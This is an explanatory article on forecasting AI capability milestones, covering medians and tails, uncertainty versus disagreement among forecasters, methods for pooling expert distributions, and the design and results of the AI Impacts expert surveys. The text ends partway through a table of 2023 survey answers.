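# Expected level and uncertainty in forecasts of AI capability milestones

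## What a forecast of an AI milestone states

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated level of capability whose first achievement can be dated, such as a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or the automation of a job. People forecast milestones because plans depend on them, from school curricula to the financing of data centres. Forecasters make a claim about where capability will be and another about how unsure they are. Newspapers and casual conversation tend to leave out the uncertainty, so the public mostly hears a single year.

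Two forecasts with the same median year can call for different plans. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Suppose that Ana and Ben both give this milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. Ana puts 80% of her probability between 2030 and 2034, Ben puts 80% of his between 2028 and 2055, and each puts 10% before that range and 10% after it. An official wants to set up a retraining scheme for programmers, which takes three years to build. If the official starts in 2027 and opens the scheme in 2030, Ana's forecast gives about a 90% chance that it will be ready in time. On Ben's forecast, there is a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before 2028, when the scheme would be a third built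 at best, so the official also needs something cruder that can start within months. Ben's 10% chance of a date after 2055 is also a reason not to hire a large permanent staff to wait for the milestone.

Real forecasters also give ranges like Ben's. In *Broad Timelines*, from the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives even odds that such AI will arrive by 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord remarks that almost anyone told "4 years" would take it to mean between three and five.

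### Middles and spreads

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 100%. A forecaster might think only five dates are possible, all equally likely: 2028, 2030, 2032, 2036 and 2054. The median is the middle date, 2032. The mean is the sum of the dates divided by five, or 2036. If the forecaster changes the last date from 2054 to 2104, the mean rises to 2046 but the median stays at 2032. The median is one of the quantiles, the values below which a stated share of the distribution lies. The 10th and 90th percentiles are also quantiles, and together they bound an 80% range.

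The spread of the dates can be measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the original example the variance is 88, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 9.4 years. Because both are calculated from the mean, they are just as sensitive as the mean to a single distant date. With 2104 in the list, the standard deviation is 29 years.

The most likely single year, or mode, can also differ from the median. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians, and so overstated how far its forecasters had moved. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human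 intellectual ability) moved from 2028, as of April 2025, to December 2030, as of January 2026.

The median is the usual central forecast. Uncertainty is the spread of one person's distribution, and disagreement is the spread of central forecasts across people. A group can have a lot of one and little of the other, so statisticians split its total variance into a part for each.

### The date form and the level form

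A forecaster can answer either of two questions about the same benchmark: when the best system will reach a score of 80, or what the best score will be at the end of 2028. Write T for the date at which AI first reaches a threshold c, and X_t for the best score by date t. If the best score never falls, then "the threshold fell by date t" and "the best score at date t is at least c" describe the same event, and so

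P(T ≤ t) = P(X_t ≥ c).

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that a score will be 80 or more at the end of 2028 also gives a 30% chance that it will first reach 80 by then, provided the score never goes down. This condition holds for a running record, but it may not hold for a quantity that can decline, such as the share of firms using AI, or for a benchmark whose owners rescore old results.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel to forecast both the 80% time horizon of AI systems at the end of 2026 and the date it would reach eight hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This horizon, as measured by the evaluation group METR, is the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were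 nearly the same, at 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments), but the median dates for an eight-hour horizon were two years apart, at 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

Taken together, the experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December takes a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only another one and a quarter doublings, but a date of 2030 spreads those over at least three years. Any single panellist may not hold both views, since each median comes from a separate ranking of answers, but a forecaster who did would need to explain why progress would slow.

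Forecasters can also change the threshold for a milestone. Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now estimated that time horizons double every 4 months rather than every 5.5, and partly because he now thought the milestone required a horizon of one year rather than three. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the milestone forward by a little over six months at a constant four-month pace, even if the forecast rate of AI progress stays the same.

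### How spread in level becomes spread in date

Suppose the best score rises along a straight line at g points a year, and the forecaster knows g but may be wrong about the height of the line. If the true line lies e points below the expected one, the crossing comes e/g years late. The standard deviations follow the same rule:

standard deviation of T ≈ standard deviation of X ÷ yearly rate of progress.

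With a standard deviation of 15 points, the date is uncertain by 0.75 years if scores rise 20 points a year, and by 3 years if they rise 5. Two people who are equally unsure about capability can therefore differ fourfold in how unsure they are about the date if they expect different rates of progress. For a quantity that grows by doubling, such as time horizons, the same calculation uses doublings instead of points. An uncertainty of one doubling makes the date uncertain by 5.5 months at Kokotajlo's old pace and by 4 months at his new one.

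The rule is only approximate, and it fails when the rate itself is uncertain. If the gap to the threshold is 30 points and the forecaster thinks rates of 5, 10 and 15 points a year are equally likely, the possible waiting times are six, three and two years. The rates are evenly spaced, but the slowest adds three years to the middle wait while the fastest removes only one. Even slower rates lengthen the wait further, and at a rate of zero the milestone is never reached. This is a large part of why distributions over dates have long right tails, meaning a thin spread of probability over very late years.

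Another, simpler reason is that a future milestone cannot arrive before today. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the year by which a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human would exist with 50% probability, and allowed any year up to 5000. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because, as they explain, outliers could fall only on the late side.

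### A chance of never

Some forecasters think that a milestone may never arrive, because the goal is out of reach, say, or because a catastrophe or a lasting ban stops the work. However small that probability is, it destroys the mean. *Never* has no year, and if one treats it as a date infinitely far off, the average is infinite too, a difficulty set out in the short note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*

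An invented forecaster gives a 20% chance of never and spreads the other 80% over this century:

| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has arrived | The same, counting only cases where it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2032 | 25% | 31% |
| 2036 | 40% | 50% |
| 2040 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2060 | 70% | 87.5% |
| 2100 | 80% | 100% |

The median is 2040, and it is perfectly well defined. The 90th percentile is "never". In the cases where the milestone arrives, the average date is about 2043, but there is no honest way to fold in the rest: if the year 3000 stands in for "never" the overall mean is 2234, and with the year 10,000 it is 3634. Medians and lower quantiles need no such stand-in, since all they require is that "never" come after every year. This is the practical case for reporting them. (A forecaster who gives "never" more than 50% has no median year either.)

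The table's last column counts only the cases in which the milestone arrives, which moves the median four years earlier, to 2036, with no change of belief. Published forecasts use both kinds of median, so comparing them can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, on that condition, a median year of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines panel medians rather than each person's own pair of answers, but the panel's figures still imply less than an even chance by the widely repeated year of 2050.

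Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", which 4.1% did for the 50% question and 16.5% did for the 90% question. The published averages exclude these answers.

### Ignorance and luck

Better evidence would reduce some of a forecaster's uncertainty. If scores could be rising by either 5 or 20 points a year, a 40-point gap could take either eight years or two to close, and another year of measurements would do much to settle which. Other uncertainty concerns events that no present measurement can settle, such as a war over Taiwan's chip factories or when somebody will have the necessary idea. Waiting a year may be sensible for a planner facing the first kind of uncertainty, but it would do little to reduce the second. Ord thinks the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us. If he is right, planners have little to gain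 by delaying.

The two are not always clearly distinct. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026) reports a small online survey by the news site Cybernews in which 52.4% of 103 AI researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Research can show whether AGI needs one, but is much less able to show when it would come.

Evidence can also change a forecast's uncertainty while barely changing its central estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model forecasters had moved their dates only slightly earlier but had become "somewhat more confident" because of better modelling and evidence. This may mean that their distribution narrowed or only that they trust the old one more, and readers need the quantiles to tell which.

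### Vague milestones and uncertain ones

A milestone is uncertain if nobody knows when it will happen, and vague if people could watch it happen and still disagree about whether it had. More evidence about AI helps with uncertainty, but fixing vagueness requires a better definition. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to climb into it, but as the haze thickens they cannot say which step took them inside.

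Surveys show how vague milestone definitions can be. Cybernews defined AGI for its respondents as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said it already existed and 3.9% said nobody could ever build it. Both shares are imprecise because the sample is small. Still, the definition left room for people to disagree about the present, and a probability distribution over future years cannot represent that disagreement. Müller and Bostrom had a milder version of this problem. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was, and the two later wished they had specified "most" professions more exactly.

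Public predictions are often even looser. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the forecasts in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody will be able to score this without a definition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes testing for AGI by training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. In October 2026 he gave a window of two to three years for AGI, but with no probability, as the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The window could be his 50% range or his 95% range, which would be very different forecasts.

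Even when a question is precise, a forecaster can be right about it and wrong about the capability people care about. The forecasting website Metaculus settles its AGI question by fixed criteria. 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, finds them too strict because they require robotics, which an AI doing remote office work would not need, and too loose because they omit the ability to complete long projects. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three stages that a loose definition combines: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and work, and when it starts to affect society measurably. They note that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

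### Who makes the forecasts

Most published forecasts come from five kinds of source, which differ in how much of the distribution they show. Surveyed researchers usually give a few dates or a few probabilities each. Standing panels of experts and superforecasters answer repeated questions, often with quantiles. Modellers derive dates by projecting a measured trend or the computing power available for AI. Online crowds revise their probabilities or trade on them from day to day. Investors mostly state no date, so an observer has to infer their expectations from the prices they pay, which also include their reward for bearing risk.

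## Separating expectation, uncertainty and disagreement in a group of forecasts

Three invented experts, Clara, David and Edith, forecast the year in which AI will reach some milestone. Clara's distribution has a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 3 years. David's has a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years, and Edith's has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 12 years. Anyone who wants one distribution for the group can average the probabilities that the three give to each year, with equal weight for each expert. Statisticians call the result a linear pool. Its spread comes partly from the experts' own doubts and partly from the distance between their views, and a short piece of algebra separates the two. (The algebra needs means, so means stand in for medians as the central forecasts here.)

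### The law of total variance

Averaging the probabilities amounts to picking one of the experts at random and then drawing a date T from that expert's distribution. Write μ_i and σ_i for the mean and standard deviation of expert i, and m for the average of the means. The distance from m to the date breaks into two steps, one from the group's mean to the expert's mean and one from there to the date:

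T − m = (μ_i − m) + (T − μ_i).

The variance is the average of this distance squared. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each step plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because μ_i − m is a fixed number for any one expert and that expert's dates fall, on average, exactly on μ_i. That leaves

pooled variance = average of σ_i² + average of (μ_i − m)².

Suppose forecaster i's distribution has mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and m is the average of the means. By the law of total variance, the variance of the equally weighted pooled distribution is the average of σ_i² plus the average of (μ_i − m)². The first term is the group's uncertainty, and the second is its disagreement.

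For the three experts, m is 2038.3. Their uncertainty is (9 + 25 + 144) ÷ 3 = 59.3. Their means are 8.3 and 3.3 years below m and 11.7 years above it, so their disagreement is (69.4 + 11.1 + 136.1) ÷ 3 = 72.2. Before rounding, the two add up to 131.6, so the pooled standard deviation is 11.5 years. Disagreement accounts for 55% of the variance, not far from the 49/51 split in one real panel of AI experts.

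Edith accounts for most of both parts. Without her, the pooled standard deviation would be 4.8 years and the share from disagreement would be 27%. With so few experts, the split depends heavily on who is on the panel.

The pooled variance alone is not enough to tell how much of the spread comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Three experts who all had a mean of 2038 and a standard deviation of 11.5 years would produce the same pooled mean and variance without disagreeing. Publishing only the pooled curve therefore hides how much the experts disagree, which is useful to know because those who do, like Clara and Edith, might learn a good deal from talking to each other. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski recommends plotting the middle half of the individual forecasts next to the pooled one.

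The law also needs every expert to have a mean, which rules out any chance of "never". A version for yes-or-no questions avoids the difficulty. Let p_i be expert i's probability that the milestone arrives by the end of some year, and p the average of these probabilities. Then

p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i.

If the experts' distributions are bell curves, Clara gives a 95% chance of arrival by 2035, David 50% and Edith 11%, for an average of 52%. The total variance is 0.250, of which 0.130 comes from uncertainty and 0.120, or 48%, from disagreement. Disagreement's share has changed because the question is different, although the experts' forecasts are the same.

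### Disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty

Many surveys collect a single year from each respondent, so the only spread available is the spread of those years. Readers can mistake it for the group's uncertainty. Suppose that three forecasters name 2034, 2035 and 2036, and that each privately has a standard deviation of 10 years. Their central forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.8 years, so a reader who saw only those forecasts would greatly underestimate how uncertain the forecasters are.

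Economists can compare disagreement with uncertainty directly because some surveys ask professional forecasters for both a best guess and a set of probabilities. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, compared matched answers for inflation and the growth of gross national product. On average, the best guesses agreed closely with the means of the probability forecasts, so they were a sound guide to the expected level. Their spread was a worse guide to uncertainty, because the standard deviation of the best guesses tended to be smaller than the standard deviations of the forecasters' own distributions.

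Lahiri and Sheng (2010) showed where the gap comes from. Disagreement is one part of a forecaster's uncertainty, and the rest is the perceived volatility of the shocks that will hit everyone between now and the outcome. In a simplified version, each forecaster's error is the sum of a common shock and a personal error, independent of each other. The common shock pushes every forecast off target by the same amount, so it does nothing to the distances between forecasts. Only the personal errors create disagreement. On a large panel, if the forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly,

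uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the common shock.

For example, if the common shock has a standard deviation of 4 years and the personal errors have a standard deviation of 3 years, each forecaster's variance is 16 + 9 = 25, which gives a standard deviation of 5 years. Their central forecasts, however, have a standard deviation of 3 years. If the common shock's standard deviation were 12 years, each forecaster's would rise to 12.4 years, but the disagreement would stay at 3 years. A war over Taiwan's chip factories would be a common shock for an AI milestone.

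The gap between uncertainty and disagreement probably grows with the length of the forecast, since a longer wait allows more shocks that affect all the forecasts. In *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, Binder, McElroy and Sheng measured uncertainty and disagreement separately at horizons of one to five years, using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Forecasts of AI milestones often look decades ahead, so the spread of best guesses is likely to leave out even more of the uncertainty.

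Forecasters can also share a mistake. If they all extend the same benchmark trend, and the benchmark is a poor guide to real work, they may agree closely and report narrow ranges. Readers then could not detect the mistake from either the disagreement between forecasters or the uncertainty they state.

Large disagreement can reveal overconfidence. If Clara and Edith each claimed a standard deviation of one year while their means were 20 years apart, at least one of them would be greatly overestimating her own accuracy. Their actual standard deviations, 3 and 12 years, are large enough that both could be honest and reasonably careful.

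### Ways to combine the forecasts

An analyst can average quantiles instead of probabilities, by averaging the dates at which the experts reach 10%, then doing the same at 20%, 50% and so on. If the three experts' forecasts are bell curves, their 10th percentiles fall at 2026.2, 2028.6 and 2034.6, which average 2029.8. An analyst can also use the median of the experts' dates at each percentile. Adamczewski points out that taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve.

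| Rule | Median | 80% range | Standard deviation | Chance by 2030 | Chance of a date after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 2034.6 | 2027.5 to 2056.3 | 11.5 years | 24% | 17% |
| Average of quantiles | 2038.3 | 2029.8 to 2046.9 | 6.7 years | 11% | 4% |
| Median expert | 2035.0 | 2028.6 to 2041.4 | 5.0 years | 16% | 0.1% |

Changing the rule cuts the 80% range from 29 years to 17 or 13, even though the three experts' views are the same in every row. It also more than halves the chance of a date by 2030, which would matter to the official planning a retraining scheme.

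Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, here 2038.3, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. For bell curves, this is because the standard deviation of the quantile average is the average of the experts' standard deviations, (3 + 5 + 12) ÷ 3 = 6.7 years, however far apart their means are.

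Quantile averaging can produce odd results. If Edith's mean moves to 2150 and nothing else changes, the quantile average centres on 2072. Its standard deviation is still 6.7 years, and its 80% range runs from 2063 to 2080. Clara and David are almost certain the milestone will arrive long before 2063, while Edith is almost certain it will not have arrived by 2080. The linear pool keeps two clumps of probability, one in the 2030s and one around 2150, which at least represents the group fairly.

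Averaging quantiles is also difficult when an expert's 90th percentile is "never". Even without such answers, very late dates dominate any average of years, as Adamczewski notes.

Taking the median expert avoids this. For the three experts, it reproduces David's curve almost exactly, since his dates lie between the other two at every percentile above the 2nd. Moving Edith's forecast to 2150 would make almost no difference. This insensitivity is useful if Edith has misread the question, but it is a serious fault if she knows something the others don't. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* describes a compromise, the exterior-trimmed pool, which drops the lowest and highest forecasts and averages the probabilities of the rest. With only three experts, trimming one from each end leaves only David's forecast. Analysts of the AI Impacts surveys of researchers disagree about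 which method to use for AI forecasts. Adamczewski uses the median but reports "very low" confidence that it improves on averaging probabilities.

Some forecasters prefer to combine experts' odds using the geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root for n experts. This gives extreme answers more influence than an ordinary average does. In Adamczewski's example, two experts give 1% and 10%, and then the first drops to 0.1%. The ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. The method suits experts whose extreme answers should be taken at face value. For arrival by 2040, Edith gives 20% and David 84%, but Clara's narrow bell curve puts her above 99.9%, at odds of more than 2,000 to one. The ordinary average is 68%, and the geometric mean of odds is 94%. Much of that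 difference comes from the far tail of Clara's curve, which she may never have thought about.

### Why a pool of good forecasts can be too cautious

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that the average of two calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if the two forecasts sometimes differ.

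Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each see a different clue to it. Each clue is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and each forecaster gives a calibrated forecast of 80% or 20%, depending on the clue. When both forecasts are 80%, their average is also 80%, but the event happens 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time because both clues point to it. The average is underconfident because the second forecaster's independent evidence doesn't raise it above 80%.

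The earlier example of common and personal errors shows the same thing for dates. Each expert's forecast has a variance of 25, of which 9 is personal error. The linear pool counts the personal errors twice, because it adds another 9 for disagreement. Its variance is therefore 34, a standard deviation of 5.8 years. On a large panel, averaging the central forecasts cancels out the personal errors, so the error in the group's mean has a standard deviation of only 4 years. Averaging quantiles gives a standard deviation of 5 years, which is closer but still too wide.

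The ranking reverses if the experts are overconfident. Suppose each claims a standard deviation of 2 years when the true figure is 5. The linear pool then has a variance of 4 + 9 = 13, or a standard deviation of 3.6 years, close to the correct 4. Averaging quantiles gives 2 years, which is far too narrow. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan partly attribute the success of linear pools in practice to their tendency to widen forecasts, since individual forecasts are often too narrow.

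Evidence from other fields is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities on professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth. They argue that averaging quantiles may give the better forecast even when the average of probabilities is already overconfident, because of the shape of the resulting distribution. Cooke's review of 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles, *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (2022), is much less favourable. It compared averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities and with weighting experts by past performance. Averaging quantiles gave the most informative distributions of the three, but they were less accurate. A standard test at the 5% level would reject their statistical accuracy in 28 of the 49 studies, whereas chance would produce only two or three rejections if they were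 accurate in every study.

Another approach is to average the probabilities and then correct the result. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies beta pooling, a method from Gneiting and Ranjan, to forecasts of when an event will occur. If F_1(t) and F_2(t) are two forecasters' probabilities that the event happens by date t, the combined probability is

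F(t) = B[ωF_1(t) + (1 − ω)F_2(t)],

where ω is the weight on the first forecaster and B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters. With both parameters at 1, B is a straight line and the formula gives the linear pool. With both at 3, it leaves 50% alone but turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%, almost exactly the correction that the two clues call for. The parameters have to come from past forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters collect these every day, but someone forecasting the automation of all human work has none for that event and has to borrow from easier questions.

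### What disagreement may contain

Whether disagreement should widen a forecast depends on why the forecasters disagree. Sometimes they know different things. Clara, for example, may work at an AI company and have seen an unreleased model. If she could describe it, David and Edith would move their forecasts towards hers, and the group's forecast could become both narrower and more accurate. Gneiting and Ranjan write that the best policy in theory is to combine the experts' information rather than their distributions. They quote an earlier paper on why this rarely works, and its reasons all apply to AI: there is too much data, companies keep secrets, and experts often cannot say what their intuitions rest on.

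People who share their information can still interpret it differently. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) discusses a study of two groups whose estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI were 0.1% and 25%. The more worried group gave weight to cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, and distrusted long arguments. More facts about current AI systems might not bring such groups' estimates closer, because the groups disagree about what the facts are evidence for. People forecasting dates can disagree in the same way, with some extending recent trends and others expecting unfamiliar obstacles.

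Vague milestones add apparent disagreement. Suppose two panellists both expect AI to be able to do a job in 2030 and companies to use it for that job in 2035, but one gives the date of the capability and the other gives the date of its use. The disagreement term in the law of total variance is then 6.25, a standard deviation of 2.5 years, even though the panellists agree on both dates.

Careless or facetious answers can matter more than any of these. In the AI Impacts survey that Adamczewski reanalysed, some researchers gave the number of years until there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000. A few enormous numbers must have produced that mean, and they would dominate any variance calculated from the answers. Perhaps some respondents meant "never" and others mistyped,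 but there is no way to tell from the survey, so analysts who drop such answers risk discarding real scepticism.

### Belief and Plausibility

A more basic objection to all these methods is that a probability combines what forecasters know with what they don't. David's 50% chance of the milestone by 2035 could be based on years of good data or on a guess. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance dominates in questions of AI risk and that a single probability hides it. He is writing about catastrophes, but the argument also applies to forecasts of dates.

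Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3 from the visible sides alone. At least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do, so the chance is between 1/6 and 4/6. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the branch of mathematics that Lohn recommends, 1/6 is the Belief in a star and 4/6 is its Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it, and the gap between the two measures ignorance.

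An expert can express this as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. David's 50% might mean [0.5, 0.5, 0], in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 50%, or [0.05, 0.05, 0.9], in which case Belief is 5% and Plausibility is 95%. Lohn shows that the two groups in the catastrophe study could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, although their probabilities were 250 times apart. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they did not know. Lohn does not claim that they did have the same Belief, since nobody asked them for these three numbers.

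He proposes to keep asking experts for probabilities, and to also ask them how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

The proposal is harder to defend once an analyst has to combine the answers. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, higher than either expert's figure. If the remainder represents confidence that no catastrophe will occur, the experts partly conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The average of the two original figures is 17.5%. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules, and the paradoxical results some produce, are an important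 shortcoming. He also accepts that analysts have had more practice with probabilities and may be better at using them.

Bayesians, who use probability for ignorance as well as for chance, reply that a person needs a probability for the hidden sides to bet consistently. Suppose a ticket pays $6 if the die shows a star. Belief and Plausibility put its value between $1 and $4, but a buyer has to accept or refuse a particular price. If each hidden side has a chance q of carrying a star, the chance of rolling one is (1 + 3q) ÷ 6. Setting q at 1/3, in line with the visible sides, gives 33%. The buyer's ignorance is reflected in how much new evidence would change that probability. If one of the hidden sides turned out to have a star, and q stayed at 1/3 for the other two, it would rise to 44%. Someone who had already seen all six sides and counted two stars would also start at 33%, but there would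 be no hidden sides left to change the estimate.

The reply doesn't settle which q to use. A buyer who gave each hidden side an even chance would start at 42% instead of 33%, and the three visible sides are too few to show which figure is better. Lohn's two extra questions would at least show how much of a forecast depends on such a choice. A Bayesian could learn much the same by asking David what he might see in the next year and how far it would move his date.

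## Surveys that ask researchers for dates

Few researchers will draw a whole probability distribution for a questionnaire, so surveys usually ask for a few points on it, and analysts estimate the rest. The largest series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she writes in the group's *FAQ*.

Respondents in every round answer questions about full automation under two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Under both definitions, respondents are asked to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

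### Who answered, and what they expected

The 2016 survey went to authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 of them responded. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues took part in a later round, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the invitations went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of these, 2,052 (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after the analysts removed people who should not have been invited.

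With a response rate that low, those who answered could differ from those who did not. Other surveys have had higher rates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) received replies from 20% of the 2,652 conference authors contacted in 2019. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) recruited people in person at three conferences, and 40% of those who agreed to receive the questionnaire completed it. According to its authors, the 2024 survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that supplied the addresses. Those researchers may well expect earlier dates. On another panel that Portfolio cites, the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of those companies did.

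The table gives the year by which each round's pooled forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | HLMI | Years ahead | Full automation of labor | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 | about 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Portfolio gives a slightly different date for HLMI in the 2022 survey, 2059. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI hardly moved, while the date for full automation of labor shifted later by almost three decades. Both dates then shifted much earlier within about a year.

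Each round invites a new set of authors, so the median can shift without anyone changing their mind. Zhang and colleagues, unusually, went back to the same people. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and matched the answers of 49. This group's date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, while the researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave 2060, close to the 2058 that the same method yields for the full 2016 sample. With only 49 people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. But it shows how far a small group can move away from the field's average, and a change in who answered could also explain part of the jump between 2022 and 2023.

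### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability, not a full probability curve. Half of the respondents estimate the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived (the fixed-probabilities form). The other half estimate the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labor (the fixed-years form).

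They then fit a gamma distribution to the three pairs. This is a family of distributions for waiting times, which starts at zero and has a long right tail. It has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ, and its density at t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ).

The shape controls how lopsided the curve is. The scale stretches it, so doubling θ doubles every quantile. If F(t) is the probability that the curve assigns to arrival within t years, and the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the least-squares fit is the pair of k and θ that makes

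[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

as small as possible.

An invented respondent, Farah, gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50, which were the median answers in the fixed-probabilities form in 2023. The best-fitting gamma distribution has a shape of about 1.59 and a scale of about 15.6 years. It gives 9.5% at 5 years, 50.4% at 20 and 89.5% at 50, all within about half a percentage point of her answers.

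The fitted curve gives only a 0.6% chance that HLMI takes more than a century, a figure Farah never gave. Her last answer left 10% for everything after 50 years, and she may have meant most of that as "never". A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it treats the whole 10% as a chance that HLMI arrives at some later date. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 15 of 164 participants gave at least one answer beyond 5,000 years, which the analysts read as "never" and left out of the fitting.

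Finally, AI Impacts combines all the fitted curves in a linear pool by averaging their probabilities for each year. Newspapers report the year in which the pooled curve crosses 50%.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

If people held a settled distribution in their heads and read answers off it, the form of the question would make no difference. It makes a large one. These are the median answers from 2023:

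| Milestone | Form | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Full automation of labor | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Full automation of labor | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | 0% | 2% | 10% |

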